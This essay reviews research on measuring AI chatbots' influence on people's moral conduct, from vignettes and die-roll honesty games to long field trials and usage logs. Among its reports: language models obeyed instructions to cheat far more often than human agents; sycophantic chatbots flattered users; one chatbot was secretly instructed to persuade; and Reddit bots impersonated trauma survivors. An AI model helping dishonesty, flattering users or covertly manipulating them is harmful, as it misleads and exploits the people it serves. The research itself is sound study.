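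Some apparent errors arise because researchers compare answers to different questions. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) studied a German programme that helps poor households replace inefficient fridges. Officials could send households a reminder letter about what they stood to lose, put a reminder inside the fridge, or assign the two methods at random to learn which worked better. While 39% of participants judged random assignment the most moral option, just over 60% of those asked what they would do said they would choose it. In a separate group of 500, each person's choice had a chance of deciding what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose random assignment, as did 67% of 75 policymakers and practitioners.

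The gap between 39% and 72% is large, but most of it appears while the choice is still hypothetical, when the question changes from "Which is most moral?" to "What would you do?" This is because people weigh moral doubts against other things, such as the value of finding out what works. The remaining rise, from just over 60% to 72%, could be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the real version had an extra option, to change nothing, and some participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a selfish reason to want the information. However, raising the chance of being invited to predict from 10% to 90% made no detectable difference.

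In the trolley experiments on AI advice, participants mostly judge whether an action is right. Someone can sincerely answer that it is right to push a stranger in front of the trolley, yet never be willing to do it.

| Choice | Said they would | Did | Stated minus real, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% | −18 |
| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% | +11 |
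| Take one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% | +24 |
| Assign households to two policies at random (Chlond and colleagues) | Just over 60% | 72% | About −10 |

### How a wrong level can give a right effect

These figures show that hypothetical answers can misstate levels, meaning how many people would do something. Experiments on AI advice are after effects, meaning how much the advice changes that number. A stated answer S can be treated as a real disposition R plus a distortion D:

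S = R + D

If one group receives advice 1 and another receives advice 2, the difference between their average answers is:

S₁ − S₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + (D₁ − D₂)

The first bracket is the real effect of the advice, and the second is the difference in how much the two groups exaggerate. If both groups exaggerate by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the experiment measures the effect correctly, even though the level measured in each group is wrong. If the advice changes how much people exaggerate, the experiment mixes that change with the real effect.

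The letters that Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote about their quarrels can illustrate both outcomes. The first row here is real data, but the other two are invented because nobody knows how many people would have sent their letters.

| | Disapproving AI | Sycophantic AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an apology or admitted fault | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| Would send it, if both groups exaggerate by 20 points | 55% | 30% | 25 |
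| Would send it, if the groups exaggerate by 35 and 10 points | 40% | 40% | 0 |

In the middle row, the letters greatly overstate how many people would apologise but measure the AI's effect exactly. In the bottom row, the AI has no effect on real apologies. Someone a chatbot has just criticised may write a contrite letter to look decent in front of the researchers, while someone it has just reassured feels less need to pretend. Both cases would produce the same letters, so researchers would have to find out who sent one, because reanalysing the letters could not tell the cases apart.

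By the same formula, failing to predict individuals need not ruin an experiment. If some people greatly exaggerate how well they would behave and others are too modest, their answers are a poor guide to what each of them would do. But random assignment spreads both kinds of people evenly across the groups, so the distortion cancels out of the comparison as long as the advice doesn't alter it. The sceptics' evidence from the mice therefore counts strongly against using a vignette to forecast someone's conduct, but much less against using one to compare two chatbots.

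The distortion was unequal in the Ugandan meals data. British participants overstated by 11 points and Chinese participants by 24. The real gap between them was 31 points, so the formula gives a stated gap of 31 + (11 − 24) = 18. The stated gap had the right direction but was more than a third too small. Researchers can't assign nationality as a treatment, but the arithmetic is the same.

Distortions also become unequal between conditions when answers approach the end of a scale. If 95% of people say they would apologise after a neutral reply, a better reply can raise that figure by at most five percentage points, even if it would lead many more people to actually apologise.

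### Real votes on citizenship

The strongest evidence that scenarios can measure effects comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave Swiss citizens descriptions of invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics, such as country of origin, and asked whom they would accept. They then compared how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the actual votes. The two matched well, and most closely when respondents compared two applicants side by side.

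This is a better test for the present question than the mouse experiment because it checks effects as well as levels. It also concerns a decision that changed people's lives. But a voter reading a leaflet about a stranger is doing almost the same thing as a survey respondent reading a vignette about one. Neither gives anything up by choosing or has to face the applicant. The result supports using scenarios to study the judgments of voters, and perhaps jurors, more than to study whether Mira rings her friend.

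A chatbot's advice also tells participants which answer to give, which an applicant's country of origin does not. Participants who find the scenario silly, or who want to please the researchers, will find it easiest to repeat the advice. This shifts the two groups' answers in opposite directions, each towards what the AI recommended, and makes the measured effect too large. It might explain part of the 38 to 59 point gap between the answers of participants given opposite advice about the bridge.

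Another experiment with the Ugandan meals, by Colman and colleagues, suggests how moral judgments might shift without a change in conduct. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, others by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the action permissible with the switch than with the photograph, as in the classic trolley problems, but there was no significant difference in how many people took it. Colman and colleagues warn that this does not prove the actions were equally common, and they found that people's judgments were still related to what they did.

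Real stakes do not necessarily make people harder to influence. Mira could lose a friendship, which gives her a reason to question a chatbot that tells her to put herself first. But she is also hurt and wants to be told she was right, far more than a stranger imagining her quarrel would. A vignette could therefore understate the chatbot's effect on her as easily as exaggerate it.

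## The case for experiments with real money and real consequences

Behavioural economists address doubts about hypothetical answers by paying people according to what they choose. Anyone can say they would be honest without giving up any money. But when reporting a higher number earns more, someone who truthfully reports a low one gives up money to be honest, and researchers can observe that choice instead of asking people to imagine it.

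List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, puts the reasoning into a formula. The value U that a person gets from a choice is:

U = (1 − ψ)π + ψM

Here π is the material gain, M is the moral satisfaction and good reputation from the choice, and ψ is the weight the person puts on M. Being watched raises ψ. In a hypothetical choice π drops out, so the answer mostly reflects M. Someone who tells a researcher that she would give $50 to charity still gets to feel generous, since "one cannot make pride hypothetical by labelling the dollars hypothetical." The formula therefore predicts that hypothetical answers will err most on questions such as charitable giving, and List cites several meta-analyses that found this. It is less informative about the mouse experiment, where the students had no money to gain or lose.

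### The die-roll task

The standard test of honesty is a task that the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. Participants learn that higher numbers earn more money, then roll a die in private and are paid for the number they report. Researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they can detect lying across a group because honest reports should average about 3.5.

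Suppose 200 people report an average of 4.0.

- Standard deviation of a single roll: √(35/12) ≈ 1.71
- Standard error of the average of 200 rolls: 1.71 / √200 ≈ 0.12
- Distance from the honest average: (4.0 − 3.5) / 0.12 ≈ 4 standard errors

Fewer than one in 10,000 honest groups of 200 would average 4.0 or higher on a die roll by luck, so some of these people lied. The average shows how much the group exaggerated in total, but the number of liars depends on how they lied. If a share p of the group reports six whatever they roll and everyone else is honest, then 3.5(1 − p) + 6p = 4.0, so p is 20%, or 40 people, about seven of whom really rolled a six. If liars instead added one to their roll, 100 people must have lied.

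To test advice, researchers give it to one randomly chosen group and see whether that group reports higher numbers than another.

### Advice and persuasion

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues paid 367 people to write advice for future participants in the die-roll task, encouraging either honesty or lying. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on this advice and had it write its own. Another 1,817 people read one piece of advice or none, rolled a die in private and were paid 50p for each point they reported. Some knew whether a person or an AI had written the advice.

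Advice to lie made people less honest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. The results were the same whether the advice came from a person or the AI, and whether or not participants knew which.

This is an effect of AI on moral conduct, measured against a group that received no advice. The bridge experiments had no such group. The similarity between AI and human advice is less informative, because GPT-J had learned from the human texts and the researchers screened both sets of advice for clarity and grammar in the same way. They also decided which advice GPT-J would give, so the experiment can't show how often an AI would recommend lying if people asked it what to do.

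The source of advice may matter more when someone else stands to lose. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), participants played three games that set their own interests against other people's. They cooperated and gave more after advice from humans than after advice from AI. In August, DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026) registered a related set of studies, *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*. In the first, 950 people will rate how socially appropriate various splits of $10 are. Some will first learn that the person dividing the money had received selfish advice.

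The largest effect on real giving comes from an AI that was trying to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whom they paid £140 an hour. In text conversations, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Maier and colleagues found no clear effect on donations when ChatGPT acted as an adviser. The two results are compatible because an adviser's role is to help people decide, not to get them to donate.

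Donating is moral conduct, but people can donate without changing their moral values. In a separate experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over coached champion debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. If the AI fundraiser also succeeded by supplying more information, donors may have applied their existing standards to more facts, as Mira did when she remembered her friend's own cancelled dinners.

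### Telling a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who instruct a machine instead of taking its advice. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The researchers knew the rolls, so they could identify individual cheats. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the numbers themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and were split into groups that instructed it in different ways.

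| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matches the roll | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matches the roll | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

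A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicit the instruction has to be. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" is plainly telling the program to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the program will make the money.

The explanation is plausible, but the last two figures probably exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed share. People choosing at random among the three sets of examples would have looked honest 33% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, but random choices would have raised those numbers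 too. The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to explain by random choice, because a careless person would be unlikely to write six accurate rules.

These two studies measure an effect on conduct, since people cheated more when they could do it through a program. But nobody set a dial for a human assistant, so the vague instruction may have caused the effect, not the machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no detectable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a fourth study, participants owed tax on their earnings, and the tax went to the Red Cross. They told AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

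When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though obeying earned them money. The four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Delegating to AI could therefore increase cheating without making anyone's morals worse, because it replaces human agents who would have refused.

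### Handing over a moral choice

In surveys and scenario studies, people tend to say that machines should not make moral decisions, partly because they doubt that machines can think or feel as people do. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether people act on this view. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants could let a $5 donation buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the real decisions. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

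In the first experiment, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the other participant. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. The conflict with the surveys is smaller than it seems, because a large majority still decided for themselves. The only human they could delegate to was also an anonymous stranger, not a doctor or priest, and someone who thinks machines make poor moral judges could still prefer one to a stranger.

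The second experiment also told some participants that the donation was imaginary, so it directly tests whether hypothetical answers accurately reflect an effect of AI.

| Who could take over the decision | Real donation | Hypothetical donation | Hypothetical minus real, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 29.7% | 25.9% | −3.8 |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% | +4.7 |
| Gap between the two | 13.8 points | 5.3 points | −8.6 |

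In the hypothetical version, people understated their willingness to delegate to an AI and overstated their willingness to delegate to a person. Both errors narrowed the gap between the two, so the gap in the hypothetical version was in the right direction but well under half its real size. Effort may explain part of the difference between the hypothetical and real results, because people in the hypothetical version did not have to pick a charity even if they declined to delegate.

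Hüholt and Szech think people use AI to escape responsibility and talk themselves into trusting it. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. That fits the theory, although the difference is small. The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit less well. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the roughly 27 people who delegated to a human, 4% said the human would decide better and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. But people may be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they are avoiding a hard choice.

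The experiment shows whom people will let decide for them, which mainly reflects how they treat machines. It does not show that an AI changed what they think is right. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer because it also measured how much people gave. Participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else, and about 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in making the transfer, although this took longer. Those who did gave significantly less. But selfish people may have been more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference alone cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone less generous.

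### Obeying and cheating machines

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether 977 Americans would obey a rule that cost them money. Each participant saw 20 ten-cent coins, and one vanished every second until the participant pressed "Stop". The rule was to wait until a minus sign became a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no penalty. When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when they read that another participant had chosen it.

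Suri and colleagues also tested whether the two rates were close enough to count as equal, instead of relying on the lack of a significant difference. They treated a gap below 6.7 percentage points as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. This is much better evidence of equality than the trolley experiments provide.

This result is evidence about obedience, though, and waiting for a plus sign has little to do with morality. Compliance was also close to the 58% to 65% found in several earlier experiments where the researchers set the rule themselves. Participants may have been obeying the researchers, since the researchers put the rule on the screen.

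Other experiments test how people treat machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises research in which people cheated about three times more when dealing with a machine than with a person, and tended to play more selfishly when computer players were present. These results may only mean that people see little wrong in cheating something that can't be hurt. To show that machines make people less moral, researchers would have to find that the same participants later cheated other people more.

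### When the AI is a script or a hidden person

Experimental economists rarely publish studies that use deception. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) gives two reasons to avoid it. People who suspect a trick behave differently. In Asch's experiments, for example, suspicious participants conformed less. People who discover that they were deceived in one experiment may also distrust the next, which harms other researchers who recruit from the same online platforms. Trust is especially important when participants are paid, because a bonus tests honesty only if they believe they will get it.

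Psychologists and computer scientists often deceive participants about AI. In some experiments the "AI" is a set of answers the researchers wrote. In others a hidden person operates it, as in Venerina and colleagues' conformity study, where an assistant played recordings. In one experiment that Collins describes, researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, then showed them predictions that were right only 58% of the time. Wolff's experiments would also break the economists' rule against deception, because they credited ChatGPT's words to human experts.

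Researchers use scripts so they can choose exactly which errors participants see. But the results apply to real AI only if participants believed the story and the script resembled a real system's output.

Avoiding deception sometimes requires workarounds. Leib and colleagues had promised to pay their advisers if readers followed the advice, but they couldn't check this because the die rolls were private, so they ran a few extra sessions in which the roll appeared on a screen. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose the rule about the coins, and it agreed 45 times. "Chosen by ChatGPT" is therefore only technically true, since the researchers wrote the rule and ChatGPT rejected it in more than half of its replies. Real language models now make most scripts unnecessary, though researchers who use them have less control over what participants read.

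### Pennies and strangers

The sums in these experiments are tiny. In the experiment on written advice, reporting a one as a six was worth £2.50, but the researchers paid only one participant in ten for the die roll, so the lie was worth 25p on average. In the delegation experiments, the ten rolls added up to 35, and the most a participant could gain by cheating was 25 cents. People with so little at stake may follow advice because they have no strong reason to resist it.

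Defenders reply that the die-roll task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. People who lie in it are also more likely to dodge fares, miss work without a reason and use deceptive sales practices. This is good evidence that the task measures dishonesty and not just a taste for games. It is weaker evidence that advice which changes behaviour in the task would also change it elsewhere. The task can correctly identify dishonest people even if advice that persuades them to add two points to a die roll would never persuade them to cheat an employer.

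It also matters who is harmed. A person who lies about a die roll takes a few pence from a research budget, which many people would consider less serious than wronging a friend. The tax experiment partly addresses this objection, because cheating there took money from the Red Cross, which participants strongly supported. But a bonus payment can't reproduce Mira's having to face her friend again.

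Small changes to a game can also change the results a lot. In the dictator game, one person divides money with a stranger. List writes that 60% to 80% of people usually give something, but more than 95% gave nothing when they had earned the money themselves and were completely anonymous. So a single game can't show how generous people are, and an effect of AI found in one version may not appear in another.

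### What the laboratory can still do

List, who is known for field experiments, nevertheless defends the laboratory. He sorts experiments by who takes part, what they face and whether they know researchers are studying them, while Alekseev and Strobel sort them by how real the AI is.

| Design | Participants | Setting | Aware of the study | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whoever is convenient, often students | Built by researchers | Yes | Whether people behave as a theory predicts when its conditions hold |
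| Artefactual field | The people the question is about | Built by researchers | Yes | Whether a laboratory result survives with experienced people |
| Framed field | The people the question is about | Natural tasks and stakes | Yes | How they act in a familiar setting when they know about the study |
| Natural field | The people the question is about | Their ordinary lives | No | The effect in that group and setting as it normally operates |

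By this scheme, most paid online experiments on AI are laboratory experiments, even though people take part from home. A company that secretly gives ordinary users different versions of its chatbot is running a natural field experiment.

List gives four reasons why a laboratory estimate differs from the effect in ordinary life: the choice of participants, the artificial setting, people's awareness of being studied, and some people's refusal to take part. Recruiting a sample that matches the census fixes only part of the first problem, because people who sign up for paid studies may differ from everyone else in ways the census doesn't record. Each step down the table removes at least one of these problems.

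Each step away from the laboratory also gives up some control. In a laboratory, researchers can make sure that everyone reads the advice assigned to them, that nobody discusses it with the other group and that nobody drops out. Chatbot users ignore replies, show them to friends and close their accounts. Laboratory researchers can also separate causes that normally occur together, as Köbis and colleagues did when they varied how explicitly people had to ask for cheating. List concludes that researchers need both laboratory and field experiments. If advice to lie worked in a die-roll game but not among a chatbot's ordinary users, researchers could look for what had protected those users.

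Natural field experiments raise an ethical problem, because people who don't know about a study can't consent to it. List points out that American research rules allow this when telling people would ruin the study and the risk to them is minimal, and that companies change their products all the time without testing the effects on anyone. These arguments may justify comparing two versions of a chatbot that a company would be willing to release anyway, but they would hardly justify secretly giving thousands of people a chatbot that encourages them to lie. Leib and colleagues could study that kind of encouragement in a game played for a few pounds.

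## The case for studying real use over weeks and months

Participants usually finish a vignette study or a die-roll game in one sitting. Advocates of long studies doubt that anyone's moral values change that quickly. If a chatbot alters how much someone thinks friends owe each other, it will probably take dozens of conversations, and the change may only become visible in a later quarrel. In ordinary use, people also decide when to ask a chatbot, which one to ask and when to stop, whereas experimenters make those choices for their participants. They also talk to friends and family, who may tell them the chatbot is wrong, or may agree with it and strengthen its effect.

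Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that friends and family can correct a sycophantic AI's influence, and that the main long-term risk is therefore damage to those relationships. In one of their experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand it (d = 0.18). If Mira reacts the same way, she may never have the conversation with her sister that would have changed her mind.

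### How small effects could build up, fade or cancel out

Suppose that Mira consults a chatbot once a week, that each conversation shifts her view by an amount e, and that a share r of any shift survives until the following week. After n conversations, the total shift is:

e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table shows the result when each conversation moves her by 0.1 standard deviations.

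| Share of a shift that survives each week | After 1 conversation | After 8 | After 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 84% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5.20 |

A single-session experiment measures only the first column, which is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish between the rows. Friends and family can also change the result. If Mira's sister argues against the chatbot every week and is just as persuasive, the chatbot's effect doesn't build up.

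The 84% is an imprecise estimate based on data from a pilot for a larger experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise made opinions more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. About 60% of the effect therefore lasted three weeks, which means about 84% carried over each week if it faded steadily. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth conversation moves Mira as much as the first, which is doubtful because by then she may already agree with the chatbot or be tired of it.

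Moral judgments may not follow the same pattern as opinions about social media. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were larger two weeks later, though it had only 53 participants.

Researchers can test whether effects accumulate by comparing repeated use with a single use followed by a wait. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes two trials that together made this comparison. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered the final survey a month later. If both groups ended up the same, the extra conversations would have added nothing. These trials varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user, but the same design would work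 for studying moral advice.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American participants to four groups for three weeks. One group talked to a sycophantic AI, one to a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one to a challenging AI that questioned their views. The fourth group only filled in surveys at the start and end. Everyone with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on subjects they picked from a list of 16. The researchers filled the list with situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

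Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming AI only with a disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral AI, so they could measure the effect of affirmation separately from that of disapproval.

| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower (d = 0.20) |
| Preference for advice from the AI relative to close friends and family | Higher (d = 0.19) |
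| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (d = 0.06) |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (d = 0.01) |

Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so the result needs replication more than a test of a main hypothesis would.

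None of the outcomes in the table is a moral judgment or an act towards another person. Intellectual humility, which includes being willing to admit one might be wrong, is probably the closest to a moral standard, and it did not change. That is somewhat reassuring, because the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice, and participants said they were more likely to act on it. In an extra experiment on single conversations about conflicts, the team also found no increase in blaming the other person.

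The results offer little support for the idea that effects build up. The preference for the AI's advice appeared early and persisted. Of the ratings participants gave after each conversation, only the feeling that the AI understood them rose over the three weeks, and it rose with the neutral AI too, though more slowly. However, the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, and a chatbot that remembered a user's past quarrels might have a growing effect.

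There was also little sign that friends protect people from the sycophantic AI's influence. Its effect did not detectably vary with the strength of participants' social networks on any of the main outcomes. With effects this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot,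 and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one of the survey questions as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion changed the result by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

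Part of the explanation is that people seldom heard the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The share would have been higher if the researchers hadn't added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was:

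0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rarity therefore explains part of the tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion. Removing it would roughly double the smaller effect, leaving a fivefold gap. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing them more often did not seem to make them more persuasive. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no build-up of the effect over time.

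Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately before and after it. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because hidden persuasion had so little effect, so we don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted. If it faded as the pilot's effect did, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.22 in three weeks, still more than six times the effect of hidden persuasion. Some of the 0.36 may also be a demand effect, since participants could tell the AI was trying to persuade them and then had to answer the same questions again.

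The experiment is a strong reason to be cautious about extrapolating from single sessions, because the effect of ordinary use also depends on how often persuasive conversations happen, how intense they are and how long their effects last.

But this experiment was on policy opinion, and the tenfold gap may not apply to moral advice. Hardly anyone brings up basic income with a chatbot. Mira brings up the quarrel herself and asks who was in the wrong, so the verdict is the main subject of the conversation rather than a passing remark. In that respect, her case is closer to the open conversation.

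People's choices may also work in the opposite direction. Those who received the hidden arguments found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas flattery seems to attract people. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Over months, users might therefore avoid a chatbot that lectures them about policy and return more often to one that takes their side.

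### Heavy users and light users

Letting people decide how much to use a chatbot makes a study more realistic but also makes the results harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing.

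Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because no group went without a chatbot, both changes could be due to something else, such as holidays or the season. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than lighter users who had started at the same level. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and their average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonely and then talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start can't rule that out.

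The same problem affects the comparison of text and voice, even though Fang and colleagues assigned participants to them at random. They report that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But the more expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 for text. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is typical among voice users but unusually keen among text users, so matching them on time compares different kinds of people.

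Studies that assign personal topics also greatly overstate how often people have such conversations, though they can still show what the conversations do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same nine combinations of topic and format. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, but only 9.6% among those who could talk about anything.

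### What usage logs can and cannot show

Companies can observe what people choose to talk about without assigning them tasks. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for people handing their moral judgments over to the AI. Severe cases, in which someone did this systematically, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

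In moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disagreed with the answer. Claude called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. Some users seemed to decide to end relationships on that basis, and no vignette or money game has stakes that high.

But logs provide no comparison group. Someone who left a partner after Claude called him abusive might have left anyway, and he might really have been abusive. Researchers also can't see what users do after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs of regret in about one conversation in 5,500, often from people who had sent a message Claude wrote and then felt it wasn't really them speaking. They found no case in this sample of someone adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values. They warn against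 taking this as good news, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and told Claude about it in the same conversation. To protect privacy, they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track anyone's standards over time.

Changes within a conversation can also mislead. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that people usually grew more positive as they talked, and took this as a sign that Claude did not reinforce negative patterns. But a chatbot that told Mira she had done nothing wrong would probably cheer her up too.

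Logs are more useful for checking whether experiments resemble actual use. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic judged Claude to be sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. An experiment in which the AI affirms everyone in every conversation therefore tests more sycophancy than Claude's users typically got. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, so people partly create the flattery they receive. The logs also contain a little evidence about friends and family. In 22% of guidance conversations, people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying so.

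### The practical obstacles

About half of American adults use chatbots, so researchers will struggle to find a group that an AI has not already influenced. Ibrahim and colleagues' fourth group had no assigned AI, but some of its members presumably used their own, which would shrink any difference between that group and the others. Researchers could restrict recruitment to people who avoid chatbots, but those people probably differ from users in other ways.

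Long studies also lose participants. In the three-week experiment, 15.7% of people with an AI did not complete all 12 conversations, and 10% of people without an AI missed a survey. Dropout was similar across the three AI groups, so it is less likely to have made those groups differ from one another, as the exclusions by Krügel and colleagues could have.

Velez and colleagues kept 81% of each group to the end, but of the 4.97 million voters they invited by email, only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. Random assignment still made the groups comparable, but people who accept such an invitation may not respond to a chatbot as most voters would.

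Outside researchers also depend on companies for data, unless they build their own chatbot and pay people to use it. When they work with a company, as the MIT researchers in Fang's team did with four co-authors from OpenAI, the company has a stake in the findings. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, so even their experiment did not show how often people would have used the chatbot unpaid. In List's scheme, their study is a framed field experiment, because participants used the chatbot for their own purposes but knew about the study.

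Finally, chatbots change faster than researchers can study them. The three-week experiment in 2026 used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the version before it when tested on conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. By the end of a year-long trial, few people might still be using the chatbot it tested.

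### The ethical limits

A researcher could avoid paying volunteers by experimenting on people without their knowledge. A team from the University of Zurich tried this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the team's AI bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some of the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

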